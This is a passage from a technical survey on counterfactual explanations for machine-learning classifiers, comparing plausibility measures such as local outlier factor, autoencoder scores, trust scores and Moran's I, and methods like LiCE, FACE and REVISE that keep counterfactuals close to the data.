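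False counterfactuals are also the ones useful for repairing a model. Delzer and Bender's procedure discards the true counterfactuals and adds the false ones to the training data with their original label, so that the model trains on images of unsmiling people with bold watermarks. The counterfactual with extra pets would help an engineer in the same way, because it shows that the bank's software rewards something irrelevant. It would be much less useful to an applicant who wants to know how to become a better credit risk.

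A test based only on likeness to the data can't distinguish a counterfactual explanation from an adversarial example. It can reject a digit with scattered dots if few real digits have them, but it would accept a photograph with a bold watermark or a customer with two more pets, because both are ordinary. Comparing the counterfactual only with cases of the target class helps when the classes look different. For example, if the target class is 9, an image that is plainly a 4 has a low density among the 9s, even if it is a normal digit.

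A plausibility score based on the density of repaid loans helps less when the classes overlap. Suppose half of a bank's past borrowers repaid their loans. In one region of the feature space, the density of all borrowers is 1 and 30% of them repaid. In another, the density is 0.25 and all of them repaid. The density of repaid loans is the density of all borrowers multiplied by the local share who repaid and divided by the bank-wide share, one half. This gives 0.6 in the first region and 0.5 in the second. The score would therefore be higher in the first region, even though most borrowers there defaulted.

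Changing the number of pets is a problem even without this overlap. If pets have nothing to do with repayment, borrowers who repaid own about as many as those who defaulted, so reporting two more makes the applicant look neither more nor less like someone who repaid. To identify the change as adversarial, the bank needs information from outside the model about whether the new answer is right. Anyone can judge whether a face is smiling, and a pathologist can judge whether tissue contains a tumour, but to learn whether a refused applicant would repay, the bank would have to lend her the money and wait.

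## How implausible counterfactuals are detected

A bank can check whether the altered applicant in a counterfactual resembles anyone in its records, even before it knows who repays. Most published detectors use some version of this check, but they measure resemblance differently, so the same counterfactual can pass one detector and fail another.

### Distances to real cases

In their 2019 workshop paper, Laugel and colleagues start with the distance between a counterfactual $e$ and $a_0$, the nearest training case that the model correctly places in the same class. A distance of 2 may be large in one dataset and trivial in another, so they divide it by the distance between $a_0$ and $a_1$, its own nearest neighbour in that class:

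$$P(e)=\frac{d(e,a_0)}{d(a_0,a_1)}.$$

A ratio near 1 means that the counterfactual is about as far from the data as real cases are from each other. Laugel and colleagues calculated this ratio on the two-dimensional iris data, using a support vector classifier with default settings. For one flower, the counterfactual from Growing Spheres had a ratio of 0.82 and the one from HCLS had a ratio of 12.98. Over the whole test set, 86.7% of HCLS's counterfactuals had ratios between 0 and 3, and others reached about 14. Almost any threshold in between would catch the counterfactuals with extreme ratios, but other datasets may have no such gap.

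The ratio needs only labelled training cases and a distance measure, but its weakness is that it depends on just two distances. Suppose two accepted loan customers have almost identical applications, 0.01 apart. A counterfactual 0.5 away from them gets a ratio of 50, even if the region is crowded. If the nearest accepted customer is an outlier, 10 units from the next accepted customer, a counterfactual 8 units from the outlier gets a reassuringly low ratio of 0.8. A low ratio also doesn't rule out a pocket, which is why Laugel and colleagues also propose the connection test.

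Local Outlier Factor (LOF) uses more neighbours. It compares the density of the data around a point with the density around the point's $k$ nearest neighbours, and a score near 1 means the two are similar. Laugel and colleagues describe their ratio as LOF with $k=1$. This is exact only for ratios above 1, because the distance LOF uses between a point and its neighbour is never shorter than the neighbour's distance to its own nearest neighbour, so the 0.82 would become 1.

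Because LOF compares locally, it can accept rare but real people whom a density threshold would reject. The 79-year-old who borrowed for a business could pass if the bank's few customers of her age are about as far from each other as she is from them. But an invented customer in the same sparse region could pass too. On time series, Delaney and colleagues found in 2020 that LOF was considerably less sensitive to out-of-distribution counterfactuals than the kernel-based detectors described below.

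LOF also ignores class labels unless it is run on data from a single class. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, give the example of a house valued below £500,000. Adding bedrooms but no floor area takes the model's valuation above that figure. The altered house is still fairly close to the housing data as a whole, but it is unlike the houses worth more than £500,000, which are bigger. An outlier check is therefore likely to flag it only if the check uses the target class alone. A catalogue of evaluation methods from the German research centre DFKI lists checks of this kind as well as checks on the full dataset.

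Another common measure averages the distance to target-class cases. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) calls it implausibility and defines it as

$$\mathrm{Imp}(x')=\frac{1}{|X_{y'}|}\sum_{x\in X_{y'}}\mathrm{dist}(x,x'),$$

where $X_{y'}$ contains training cases of the target class. One odd neighbour hardly affects an average, but the average can reward a point in the middle of nowhere. If the target class forms a ring of radius 1, the empty centre has a mean distance of 1, while a real case on the ring has a mean distance of about 1.27. Using only the nearest few cases, as Liedeker and colleagues do, avoids this.

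All these measures depend on the choice of distance. Sokol and colleagues observe that implementations usually fall back on generic distances such as Euclidean or Gower's. Gower's is the better default for a table with both numeric and categorical columns, because it scales each numeric difference by the column's range and counts a changed category as a full difference of 1. But it treats each column separately, so it ignores correlations between features, as the searches themselves do.

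### Outlier detectors and density estimates

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the training data and rejects whatever falls outside. A kernel, a function that turns the distance between two points into a similarity, determines how tightly the boundary follows the data. Isolation Forest splits the data at random thresholds on random features and counts the splits needed to isolate a point, which is usually a small number for an outlier. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) still uses these two methods and local outlier factor (LOF) as its three plausibility tests.

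Neither detector needs access to the classifier. The user of a one-class SVM sets in advance roughly what share of the training data may fall outside the boundary. If that share is 5%, the detector will classify about one in twenty real customers as implausible. A pass rate for counterfactuals is therefore hard to interpret without the pass rate for real cases that the detector has not seen. If 88% of counterfactuals and 90% of real cases pass, there is hardly a problem. If 99% of real cases pass, the counterfactuals fail twelve times as often.

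Density estimates give a number instead of a verdict. A kernel density estimate places a small bump $K_b$ of width $b$ on each of the $n$ training cases and averages them:

$$\hat q(x')=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_b(x'-x_i).$$

With narrow bumps, only near-copies of training cases score well. With wide bumps, cases that fall between real ones can also score well, such as one with two and a half rooms. The method works best with few features, because the number of training cases it needs grows very quickly as features are added.

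For images, researchers can instead use the likelihood under a deep generative model. However, Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021) warn in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations* that such likelihoods can fail to detect out-of-distribution inputs, citing 2019 work by Nalisnick and colleagues.

### Autoencoder scores

A single autoencoder, as in *Fair Recourse for All*, can easily miss an implausible counterfactual, because a low reconstruction error may only mean that the input hasn't changed much. Van Looveren and Klaise show a handwritten 5 that a search altered until the classifier labelled it a 3. An autoencoder trained on all ten digits reconstructs the altered image as a clear 5.

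Van Looveren and Klaise therefore train a separate autoencoder for each class. If $A_t$ is the one for the target class, $A_o$ the one for the original class and $A$ the one for all classes, their scores are

$$\mathrm{IM1}(x')=\frac{\|x'-A_t(x')\|_2^2}{\|x'-A_o(x')\|_2^2+\epsilon},\qquad \mathrm{IM2}(x')=\frac{\|A_t(x')-A(x')\|_2^2}{\|x'\|_1+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. IM1 is low when the target-class autoencoder reconstructs the counterfactual better than the original-class one. IM2 is low when the target-class and general autoencoders produce similar reconstructions.

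The unconvincing 3 has an IM1 of 1.81. A 6 made from another 5 using prototypes, which are averages of target-class cases, has an IM1 of 1.04 and looks like a 6. Their IM2 values are much closer, at 0.15 and 0.12. Averaged over 1,500 digits, adding prototypes to a plain search reduced IM1 from 1.56 to 1.16. On a table of 30 measurements of breast cells, IM1 fell from 2.07 to 0.94. An IM1 of 1 is a poor threshold for plausibility because, on digits, even the counterfactuals made with prototypes score above 1 on average, meaning that the original class's autoencoder still reconstructs them slightly better than the target class's does.

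In *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) tested IM1 and IM2 on three kinds of counterfactual: a search modelled on the 2017 one, the prototype method, and their own earlier method, which uses a generative model. On MNIST digits, both scores were best for the generative method, whose images looked the most realistic. On photographs of faces with and without makeup, the three IM1 averages were 0.98, 0.99 and 1.03, and the 2017-style search scored best even though its changes were small and unrealistic. This is probably because faces with and without makeup are so alike that either autoencoder reconstructs both, which keeps the ratio close to 1 whatever the counterfactual looks like.

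IM2 has further faults. Hvilshøj and colleagues found that it scored an almost black image better than a recognisable 8, presumably because an image with little in it is easy to reconstruct. *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (2021) left IM2 out because its values for junk data did not differ significantly from those for real data.

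Scores from different papers are often not comparable. Hvilshøj and colleagues scored the same digit counterfactuals with pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5 and again from 0 to 1, retraining the autoencoders each time. Multiplied by 100, the prototype method's IM2 was 0.53 on the first scale, and the generative method's was 1.47 on the second. Comparing those two numbers would favour the prototype method, although the generative method scored better on both scales. These metrics also require training an autoencoder for every class, which is one reason Delaney and colleagues did not use IM1 in 2021.

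### Dropout and trust scores

A classifier's own confidence is the easiest thing to check. Neural networks usually end in a softmax layer, which turns their class scores into probabilities. These probabilities measure how each class scores relative to the others, and they add up to 1 even when the input belongs to none of the classes.

Monte Carlo dropout tests how stable that preference is. It switches off a random selection of neurons, records the prediction, and repeats this many times. With $T$ repetitions and $\Theta_t$ standing for the network left after the $t$-th selection, the averaged prediction is

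$$p(y\mid x)\approx\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p(y\mid x,\Theta_t).$$

A large spread among the predictions suggests that the network has seen few similar inputs. A low average is harder to interpret, since a realistic image halfway between a 3 and a 5 would also produce one. Most minimal counterfactuals lie just across the decision boundary, so their averages are likely to be middling whether or not they are realistic. The method requires access to the network, which must contain dropout layers.

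The trust score needs only the training data and the predicted class. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*. They first remove the most isolated training cases from each class, judging isolation by the distance to the tenth nearest neighbour. If $H_c$ is what remains of class $c$ and $h(x)$ is the predicted class, the score is

$$\xi(x)=\frac{\min_{c\neq h(x)}d(x,H_c)}{d(x,H_{h(x)})}.$$

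A score of 2 means the nearest other class is twice as far away as the predicted one. A score below 1 means another class is closer.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a high score implies that the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score implies that it disagrees. For counterfactuals, this is close to Freiesleben's question of whether the new class is right. But the proof assumes that when one class is much closer than another, it is also more probable, which nobody can check where there are no data. In their experiments, the score identified correct and incorrect predictions better than the classifier's own confidence on five datasets with a small or moderate number of features. On images it gave little or no improvement, and they describe the result for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, as essentially negative.

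The trust score is a ratio of distances, so it doesn't measure how far a point is from the data. A point 1 unit from its own class and 2 units from the nearest other class gets the same score as a point 100 units from its own class and 200 from the other.

### Clothing among the digits

Delaney and colleagues compared several of these measures in 2021. They trained a network on MNIST digits, where it reached 98.93% accuracy, and then gave it clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST. Both datasets contain greyscale images of the same size, but none of the clothing pictures shows a digit, so a good detector should reject them all.

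Softmax confidence failed badly at flagging images that were not digits. The network often classified shirts as 8s with about 99% confidence, and it classified one pair of trousers as a 7 with 99.21% confidence. The trousers had a trust score of 0.907. Clothing images had an average trust score of 0.971, significantly lower than that of real digits. Delaney and colleagues suggest that the scores were close to 1 because clothing is about equally unlike every digit. The images that local outlier factor (LOF) flagged, using ten neighbours, also averaged 0.971, compared with 1.319 for the images it passed. Trust scores had a correlation of about 0.78 with the average prediction from 100 rounds of dropout.

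Detecting clothing among digits is an easy test, because a counterfactual usually differs from the data much more subtly. For a harder test, the researchers used three methods to generate counterfactuals for the 107 digits that the network had misclassified. The table gives the averages.

| Method | Dropout mean | Dropout standard deviation | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype method | 0.667 | 0.242 | 0.977 |
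| Search modelled on the 2017 one | 0.761 | 0.294 | 1.017 |
| Nearest unlike neighbour | about 0.93 | unclear | 1.180 |

The paper's table gives the same dropout figures for the nearest unlike neighbour as for the 2017-style search, apparently by mistake, so the 0.93 comes from the text.

Real neighbours were bound to get good trust scores, because the score measures closeness to the training data and they are part of that data. The prototype method, whose images were often blurred and ambiguous, scored 0.977, almost the same as the average for clothing. A blurred digit between a 3 and a 5 can score about 1 because it is close to both classes, while a picture of trousers can get the same score because it isn't close to any class.

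The minimally perturbed counterfactuals from the 2017-style search got nearly the same trust scores as the original misclassified images. Many looked no different from the originals, as adversarial examples do, but their trust scores did not set them apart and were even slightly higher than those of the prototype method's images. The dropout results were mixed, since the minimal changes had the higher mean, which is better, but also the higher standard deviation, which is worse.

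This failure may be partly due to the choice of images. Suppose a correctly classified digit is 10 units from its own class and 13 from the nearest other class, which gives a trust score of 1.3. An invisible change that flips the prediction leaves both distances almost the same but swaps their places in the ratio, so the score falls to about 0.77, a clear warning. The misclassified digits already had scores near 1, so inverting the ratio would barely change them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether trust scores would catch minimal counterfactuals for correctly classified images, the kind most explanations are about.

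### Adding a test for adversarial changes

A faint adversarial change moves an image only slightly away from the data, so an out-of-distribution detector can easily miss it. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, note that most studies of such detectors neglect adversarial examples, so a detector that separates clothing from digits may never have been tested on an altered digit.

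*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proposes to evaluate image counterfactuals with both kinds of test. It first checks validity. A second classifier, called an oracle, then helps to weed out adversarial changes, much as Bender and colleagues later did with copies of the explained classifier. For realism, the paper recommends the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features a network extracts from real images and from counterfactuals. If these features have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, then

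$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2^2+\mathrm{tr}\bigl(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\bigr).$$

In the paper's main experiment, counterfactuals made for four of the networks scored between 0.29 and 0.36 with one oracle, and those made for a network listed as RandomNet scored zero. These low scores mean that most of the changes did not carry over to the oracle.

Hvilshøj and colleagues had already recommended a similar combination in 2021, and their results show why one test is not enough. On MNIST, the generative method's digits looked more realistic than those from the 2017-style search, but the paper's version of FID favoured the search (50 against 91, where lower is better). An oracle trained on the same digits agreed with the explained classifier on 93% of the generative method's counterfactuals and 73% of the search's, which matches how the digits looked. On faces, both measures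 favoured the generative method.

Oracle scores are noisy. When Hvilshøj and colleagues rescaled the pixels and retrained the oracle, the score for the same counterfactuals fell from 73% to 48%, while the generative method's score moved by only about one point. Using several oracles would be safer than using one for changes that barely cross the decision boundary.

For images with several labels, Hvilshøj and colleagues propose the Label Variation Score. They train a classifier for each label and measure how much its prediction changes between the original image and the counterfactual. Adding makeup to a face may reasonably change the prediction for "lipstick" but should not affect the one for "smiling". The score can reveal a counterfactual that alters a watermark instead of a smile, provided that the classifier for smiling hasn't learned to use the watermark too.

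Combining tests can also increase false alarms. If each of two detectors rejects 5% of real cases, together they reject between 5% and 10%. Some faults will still pass both. For example, a counterfactual that adds two pets to a loan application can pass if the second model was trained on the same records.

### Five methods and nine networks

The measures so far compare a counterfactual with data or ask a model about it. Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026), in *Does Target Class Matter?*, propose a measure that needs only the image. Moran's I, a statistic that geographers use for maps, measures whether neighbouring pixels have similar values:

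$$I=\frac{n}{W}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}(x_i-\bar x)(x_j-\bar x)}{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of pixels, $x_i$ the value of pixel $i$ and $\bar x$ the average value. The weight $w_{ij}$ is 1 if pixels $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and $W$ is the sum of the weights. In a strip of four pixels with the values 0, 0, 1, 1, where only adjacent pixels are neighbours, $I$ is 0.33. With the values 0, 1, 0, 1 it is −1.

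Kareem and colleagues count all eight surrounding pixels as neighbours. In one of their examples, four methods turn a 7 that scores 0.723 into a 3. The resulting images score between 0.451 and 0.728, and the lowest-scoring image has a checkerboard pattern in one corner. With eight neighbours, however, a checkerboard scores about the same as random noise, because each pixel's four diagonal neighbours match it and cancel out the four that don't. A full checkerboard of 28 by 28 pixels scores about −0.02.

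Moran's I detects little besides broken texture. A smooth picture of trousers could still pass the check as a 3, and a change too faint to see hardly affects the score. Kareem and colleagues therefore propose using it alongside other measures to filter out certain implausible images.

They tested five methods on MNIST and on the CIFAR-10 photographs, using nine networks and 100 images with every possible target class. Min-Edit, C-Min-Edit and PIECE search the internal coordinates of an image generator. The other two, a version of the 2017 search and the prototype method, come from the Alibi software library. The table shows the average for each dataset, MNIST first. "Similarity" replaces distance in the mean-distance formula with a measure of image similarity, so higher is better, although the paper still calls it implausibility.

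| Method | Reached the target class | IM1 (lower is better) | Similarity | Moran's I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Min-Edit | 69%, 99% | 3.31, 1.05 | 0.56, 0.010 | 0.69, 0.86 |
| Min-Edit | 62%, 98% | 3.46, 1.05 | 0.57, 0.010 | 0.70, 0.86 |
| PIECE | 27%, 75% | 3.03, 1.04 | 0.57, 0.011 | 0.70, 0.87 |
| 2017-style search | 61%, 92% | 1.60, 1.08 | 0.50, −0.006 | 0.68, 0.82 |
| Prototype method | 67%, 66% | 1.08, 1.02 | 0.14, −0.007 | 0.50, 0.50 |

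Of the five methods, the prototype method has the best IM1 on both datasets and the worst Moran's I, so whether a researcher would rank it as the most or least plausible depends on which of the two metrics they use alone.

For individual counterfactuals, the rank correlation between IM1 and similarity was 0.014 on MNIST and −0.066 on CIFAR-10. Because lower IM1 and higher similarity are better, the two measures agreed very slightly on CIFAR-10 and, if anything, disagreed slightly on MNIST. The correlation between Moran's I and similarity was 0.262 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST figure is the strongest agreement in the study, and most of it seems to come from the prototype method, which scored low on both measures. Kareem and colleagues say that the agreement does not extend to the other methods.

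Some of the numbers are weak evidence for either side. On MNIST, the three generator-based methods have average IM1 scores of 3.0 to 3.5, with a standard deviation of about 10. Since IM1 is always positive, a few counterfactuals must have extremely high scores, and these may account for the prototype method's lead. On CIFAR-10, all the IM1 averages lie between 1.02 and 1.08, and the averages for faces in the 2021 study were similarly close together. Similarity on CIFAR-10 is close to zero for every method, but a real photograph of a frog would probably also score close to zero when averaged against many other frogs.

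The methods were also scored on different tasks. The plausibility scores cover only counterfactuals that reached the target class. On MNIST, PIECE reached it in 57% of attempts to turn a 4 into a 9 but only 9% of attempts to turn a 7 into a 6, so its scores come disproportionately from easy changes. *CONFEX* (2025), which also scores only valid counterfactuals, reports whenever a method's validity falls below 90%. Under a similar rule, every method on MNIST would carry a warning. The Alibi methods also explained separately trained copies of most networks, whose accuracies differed from the originals' by up to about five percentage points.

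### What to conclude when the measures disagree

Correlations this low mean the measures are not interchangeable. A claim that one method produces more plausible counterfactuals than another holds only for the measure used, so an author who tries several measures and reports one can choose which method looks best.

Measures can disagree without all being wrong, because they may measure different properties. IM1 measures whether an image is closer to one class than another, and Moran's I measures whether it is smooth. If an image is a recognisable 3 with a checkerboard in the corner, the two scores can disagree and both be right. A majority vote does not reliably resolve such disagreements, because three measures based on pixel distance will tend to share the same mistakes.

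Deciding which measure is right requires an independent standard. Researchers could plant known faults in real cases, such as a spike in a heart recording or a fractional number of rooms, and count how many each measure detects. The clothing images and junk data that exposed IM2's flaws are crude versions of this test. Human ratings are another standard, but so far an unstable one. In the study by Liedeker and colleagues, the correlations between metrics and ratings varied widely across datasets.

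For tables, the most reliable checks are rules about what each column can contain, since no distance or density score reliably rejects 2.312 rooms or a person with two occupations. It then makes sense to apply LOF or a density estimate to the target class alone, with unseen real cases as a baseline. A trust score adds a comparison with the other classes and works best with a moderate number of features. Moran's I is useless for tables because column order is arbitrary, so it doesn't matter which columns are next to each other.

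For images, pixel distances are a poor basis for any of these scores. Oracles can detect changes that work on only one network. Metrics that compare learned features, such as FID, can show whether a set of counterfactuals looks realistic as a whole, but not whether a single image does. Moran's I takes little compute and can be used to filter out noise and checkerboard patterns. IM1 is worth computing only when there are few classes and they look clearly different, as with handwritten digits but not with faces that differ only in makeup.

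## Keeping counterfactuals close to the data, and what that costs

Many methods restrict the search for counterfactuals so that implausible points score badly or never come up, rather than leaving a detector to reject them afterwards. They may start from real cases, add a likelihood or outlier term to the objective, allow only paths through regions dense with data, or search the latent space of a generative model. Each restriction rules out some candidates, often including the ones closest to the original input. Researchers disagree about whether the remaining counterfactuals still explain the model.

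### Building on real cases

The nearest unlike neighbour is a real case by definition, but it usually differs from the input in many features. Adaptation methods therefore copy only some of its values into the input. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and wants £9,000 over two years. The most similar accepted customer earned £34,000, borrowed £6,000 over three years and had £2,000 more in savings. Instead of copying all four values, an adaptation method can copy just the income and the loan size if those two changes flip the decision. Each copied value comes from a real record, but perhaps nobody has ever had the resulting combination of values. Spliced time series have the same weakness.

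PROPLACE blends real cases instead of copying from them. *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (Němeček, Pevný and Mareček, 2024) describes it as a search within the convex hull of the input and its nearest neighbours, which is the set of all their weighted averages. A blend cannot be more extreme than the cases it comes from, but it can fall in a gap between two groups of customers. Němeček and colleagues add that when the input lies in a sparse region, its neighbours may be outliers themselves.

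Experiments with PROPLACE show how much proximity and sparsity a method can lose by keeping counterfactuals close to the data. On the Adult dataset, PROPLACE changed 4.8 features on average and moved the input by 23.2, measured with the MAD-scaled distance. A search with no plausibility condition changed 2.2 features and moved it by 5.8. For one refused applicant in the German Credit data, PROPLACE's counterfactual cut the loan to less than a third of the amount requested, while the search with no plausibility condition kept the amount and shortened the loan by a month.

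### A likelihood term in the objective

*DACE* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2020) uses a mixed-integer solver to minimise the sum of two penalties. One is a version of the Mahalanobis distance, which penalises changes more heavily when they go against the correlations in the data. The other is the local outlier factor with a single neighbour. Mixed-integer solvers handle whole numbers and continuous values together and, given enough time, can prove that no better solution exists. The method is hard to scale because the number of constraints grows with the square of the number of training cases. For 10,000 cases, it is on the order of 100 million.

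Němeček and colleagues avoid this growth in their own method, LiCE, by first fitting a model of the data's likelihood and then giving the solver that model instead of the cases. The model is a sum-product network, which builds a joint distribution out of simple ones. Product nodes multiply the probabilities of separate features, and sum nodes take weighted averages of the results.

Imagine that half of a bank's customers belong to a group in which 90% take small loans and 80% borrow for a short time. In the other half, 20% take small loans and 10% borrow for a short time. Within each group, size and duration are independent. The probability of a large loan over a short time is then

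$$0.5\,(0.1\times0.8)+0.5\,(0.8\times0.1)=0.08.$$

Multiplying the overall rates of large loans and short loans, both 45%, would give 0.20. The network therefore reflects how rare large, short loans are, although each product inside it treats loan size and length as independent.

The solver needs linear formulas, so LiCE works with logarithms and replaces each sum with its largest term. In the example that term is 0.04, half the true value, which is the worst possible error for a sum of two terms. In the experiments the average error was at most 0.53 on the logarithmic scale, or about 3%. The approximate likelihood is never higher than the true one, so a counterfactual that passes a likelihood threshold in the solver also passes it under the full network.

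With $\hat p$ as the estimated likelihood, LiCE solves

$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x')-\alpha\log\hat p(x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')=y',\;\; \log\hat p(x')\ge\delta,$$

together with rules about which features may change. Němeček and colleagues tested the two likelihood conditions separately. One version has only the threshold $\delta$, set to the median of the training data. The other drops the threshold and uses a weight $\alpha$ of 0.1.

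The drawbacks of the threshold varied greatly between datasets. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of borrowers, it reduced the average negative log-likelihood from 27.9 to 18.3 (lower means more likely). But it nearly doubled the distance, from 5.9 to 11.0, and raised the number of changed features from 2.1 to 4.4. The solver found a counterfactual for only 60% of inputs within two minutes. On German Credit, the negative log-likelihood fell from 43.6 to 29.9 with no increase in distance and no loss of coverage.

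A median threshold is also strict, since half of the real training cases fail it. The 79-year-old business borrower from earlier would very likely be among them. The weighted version had almost complete coverage and hardly changed the distance, but it did not improve the likelihood on the Adult dataset.

Černý, Němeček and colleagues (2025) adapted LiCE to recommender systems in *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations*. Their example is a user who gave *Pulp Fiction* four stars and asks why a service recommended *Kill Bill*. An explanation that the recommendation would disappear if the user had given three stars is more plausible than one that changes the rating to one star. In the experiments, a counterfactual could only remove or reduce past interactions, and the recommended item had to drop out of the user's top five or ten.

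The trade-off was similar to the one for loans when the data were histories recording only whether a user interacted with an item. On Amazon book reviews, the average explanation removed 1.08 interactions without a likelihood term and 2.60 with the median threshold, while the log-likelihood rose from −19.6 to −12.1. On Yelp, the average number of removals rose from 1.65 to 4.16. The Netflix figures are less trustworthy because the average without a likelihood term was 0.69 removals. The smallest possible change is one removal, so some of the explanations must have changed nothing.

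Černý and colleagues estimated likelihoods over categories of items, and the success of the threshold version depended on how they summarised each category. When they recorded only whether a user had any interaction in a category, it succeeded for 86% to 100% of recommendations. When they counted the interactions, it failed for every recommendation on Yelp and Netflix. In nearly 99% of all its failures, the solver proved that no solution existed, so more computing time would not help. In those cases, the designer has to lower the threshold or give the user no explanation.

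### Paths through dense regions

A counterfactual that is likely under the data may still be out of reach for the person who receives it. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a low-skilled mortgage applicant who is told to double their salary, which may be hard without acquiring skills first. The method looks for a real case that the applicant could reach in small steps, each from one person in the data to a similar one.

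1. Make every training case a node in a graph. Link two cases if they are at most $\varepsilon$ apart and a person could move from one to the other.
2. Give each link a cost that rises with its length and falls with the estimated density at its midpoint:

$$w_{ij}=-\log\hat p\!\left(\frac{x_i+x_j}{2}\right)\cdot\|x_i-x_j\|.$$

3. Mark as targets the cases that the model places in the desired class with enough confidence and that lie in a dense enough region.
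4. Find the cheapest route from the applicant to a target with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths.

Suppose an accepted customer is 2 units from the applicant, but the density halfway between them is 0.01. The direct link has a weight of $2\times4.61=9.2$. A detour through another customer has two links of 1.5 units, each with a midpoint density of 0.3, so its total weight is $2\times1.5\times1.20=3.6$. FACE selects the detour, although it is 50% longer. The formula assumes densities between 0 and 1, because the logarithm would make the weight negative for densities above 1.

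A FACE path starts from the applicant and has to cross the decision boundary, unlike the paths in Laugel and colleagues' test for justified counterfactuals. An applicant can also delete links, for example to rule out any route that involves a divorce.

FACE guarantees that the counterfactual and every step on the path to it are real cases, but such a path may not exist. On a toy dataset, Poyiadzi and colleagues linked each case to at most two neighbours within 0.25 units and got no counterfactual. Raising the limits to four neighbours and 0.35 units gave a good one, while ten neighbours and 0.80 units gave a bad one. The method also needs the training data whenever someone asks for an explanation. One common implementation stores a table of all pairs of cases, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of cases. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022)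 therefore used only a sample of the data, which leaves fewer paths.

A deeper weakness is that the stops on the path are different people. A dataset may contain a gradual series of customers from low to high income even if none of them has gone from one to the other. Poyiadzi and colleagues left it to future work to check whether the suggested changes match those that people really make.

The comparison by Němeček and colleagues includes FACE and C-CHVAE, the method that searches a generative model's coordinates. The table gives the averages for the Adult dataset. The last three columns cover only valid counterfactuals.

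| Method | Valid | Actionable | Distance | Features changed | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plausibility condition | 100% | 100% | 5.8 | 2.2 | 17.8 |
| LiCE, weighted | 100% | 100% | 5.6 | 2.1 | 18.1 |
| LiCE, threshold | 91% | 91% | 9.7 | 3.0 | 12.9 |
| FACE | 80% | 45% | 14.3 | 3.7 | 14.5 |
| PROPLACE | 80% | 55% | 23.2 | 4.8 | 15.4 |
| C-CHVAE | 13% | 9% | 8.2 | 2.8 | 18.0 |

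LiCE has an advantage in the last column because the same sum-product network guides its search and scores the results. The coverage figures may also understate what its rivals can do. FACE and PROPLACE both reached exactly 79.8% on Adult and 28.2% on German Credit, which would be unlikely if they failed for unrelated reasons. The inputs came from both classes, but the implementations may have searched for counterfactuals in only one direction. The distances are harder to dismiss, and Němeček and colleagues report similar results for the inputs on which every method succeeded.

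### Searching a generative model's coordinates

A generative model turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic input. REVISE, which *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (2019) introduced, changes the code instead of the input. It uses a variational autoencoder, whose encoder turns an input into a code and whose decoder $G$ turns the code back into an input. With $\ell$ as the prediction loss, the search minimises

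$$\ell\bigl(f(G(z')),y'\bigr)+\lambda\,d\bigl(x,G(z')\bigr).$$

The search can find only counterfactuals that the decoder can produce. Suppose the customers' standardised income and spending have a correlation of 0.9, and the decoder turns a single code $z$ into $(z,z)$. If the classifier requires an income above 1, raising the code above 1 meets the requirement but raises spending along with income. If the classifier requires income to exceed spending by 2, no code produces a counterfactual. Encoding and decoding can also change the customer before the search starts. The encoder might map a customer at (0.3, −0.1) to the code 0.1, which the decoder turns into (0.1, 0.1). That change has nothing to do with the classifier, but it becomes part of the explanation.

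Dombrowski and colleagues avoid this loss with a normalizing flow, a network that can be run backwards exactly. They follow the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the code. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the flow, a small step of this kind moves the input by

$$\delta x\approx\lambda\,JJ^{\top}\nabla f(x),$$

where $\lambda$ is the step size. The factor $JJ^\top$ shrinks the step in directions in which the generator's output hardly varies, which for a well-trained flow are the directions that leave the data manifold.

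For the two correlated features, a flow that fits the data perfectly makes $JJ^\top$ equal to the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Multiplying the income-only classifier's gradient, (1, 0), by $\Sigma$ gives (1, 0.9), so spending rises almost as much as income. For the classifier based on the gap between income and spending, the gradient (1, −1) becomes (0.1, −0.1), which has the same direction but a tenth of the length. With enough steps, the search would still reach the improbable customer at (1, −1). The guarantee of staying on the manifold therefore depends on the data being confined to a thin region, as well as on how well the flow has learned that region.

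Flows also use a lot of memory, because every layer must have as many dimensions as the data. For large images, Dombrowski and colleagues use autoencoders and generative adversarial networks, which scale better but have weaker guarantees. An autoencoder is exactly invertible on the data only if it is perfectly trained and its code has the same dimension as the manifold. A generative adversarial network has no encoder, so one must search for the code that best reproduces the input.

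Even a very probable latent code can decode to a poor image. *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows* (Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues, 2026) adds a density term to a latent search. It compares this method, PLACE, with REVISE and with CLARITY, which trains classifiers directly on the codes. The task was to flip a classifier's decision about whether a face was smiling.

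| Method | Log density of the code (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | −1,909 | 443 | 265 |
| PLACE | −1,951 | 124 | 93 |
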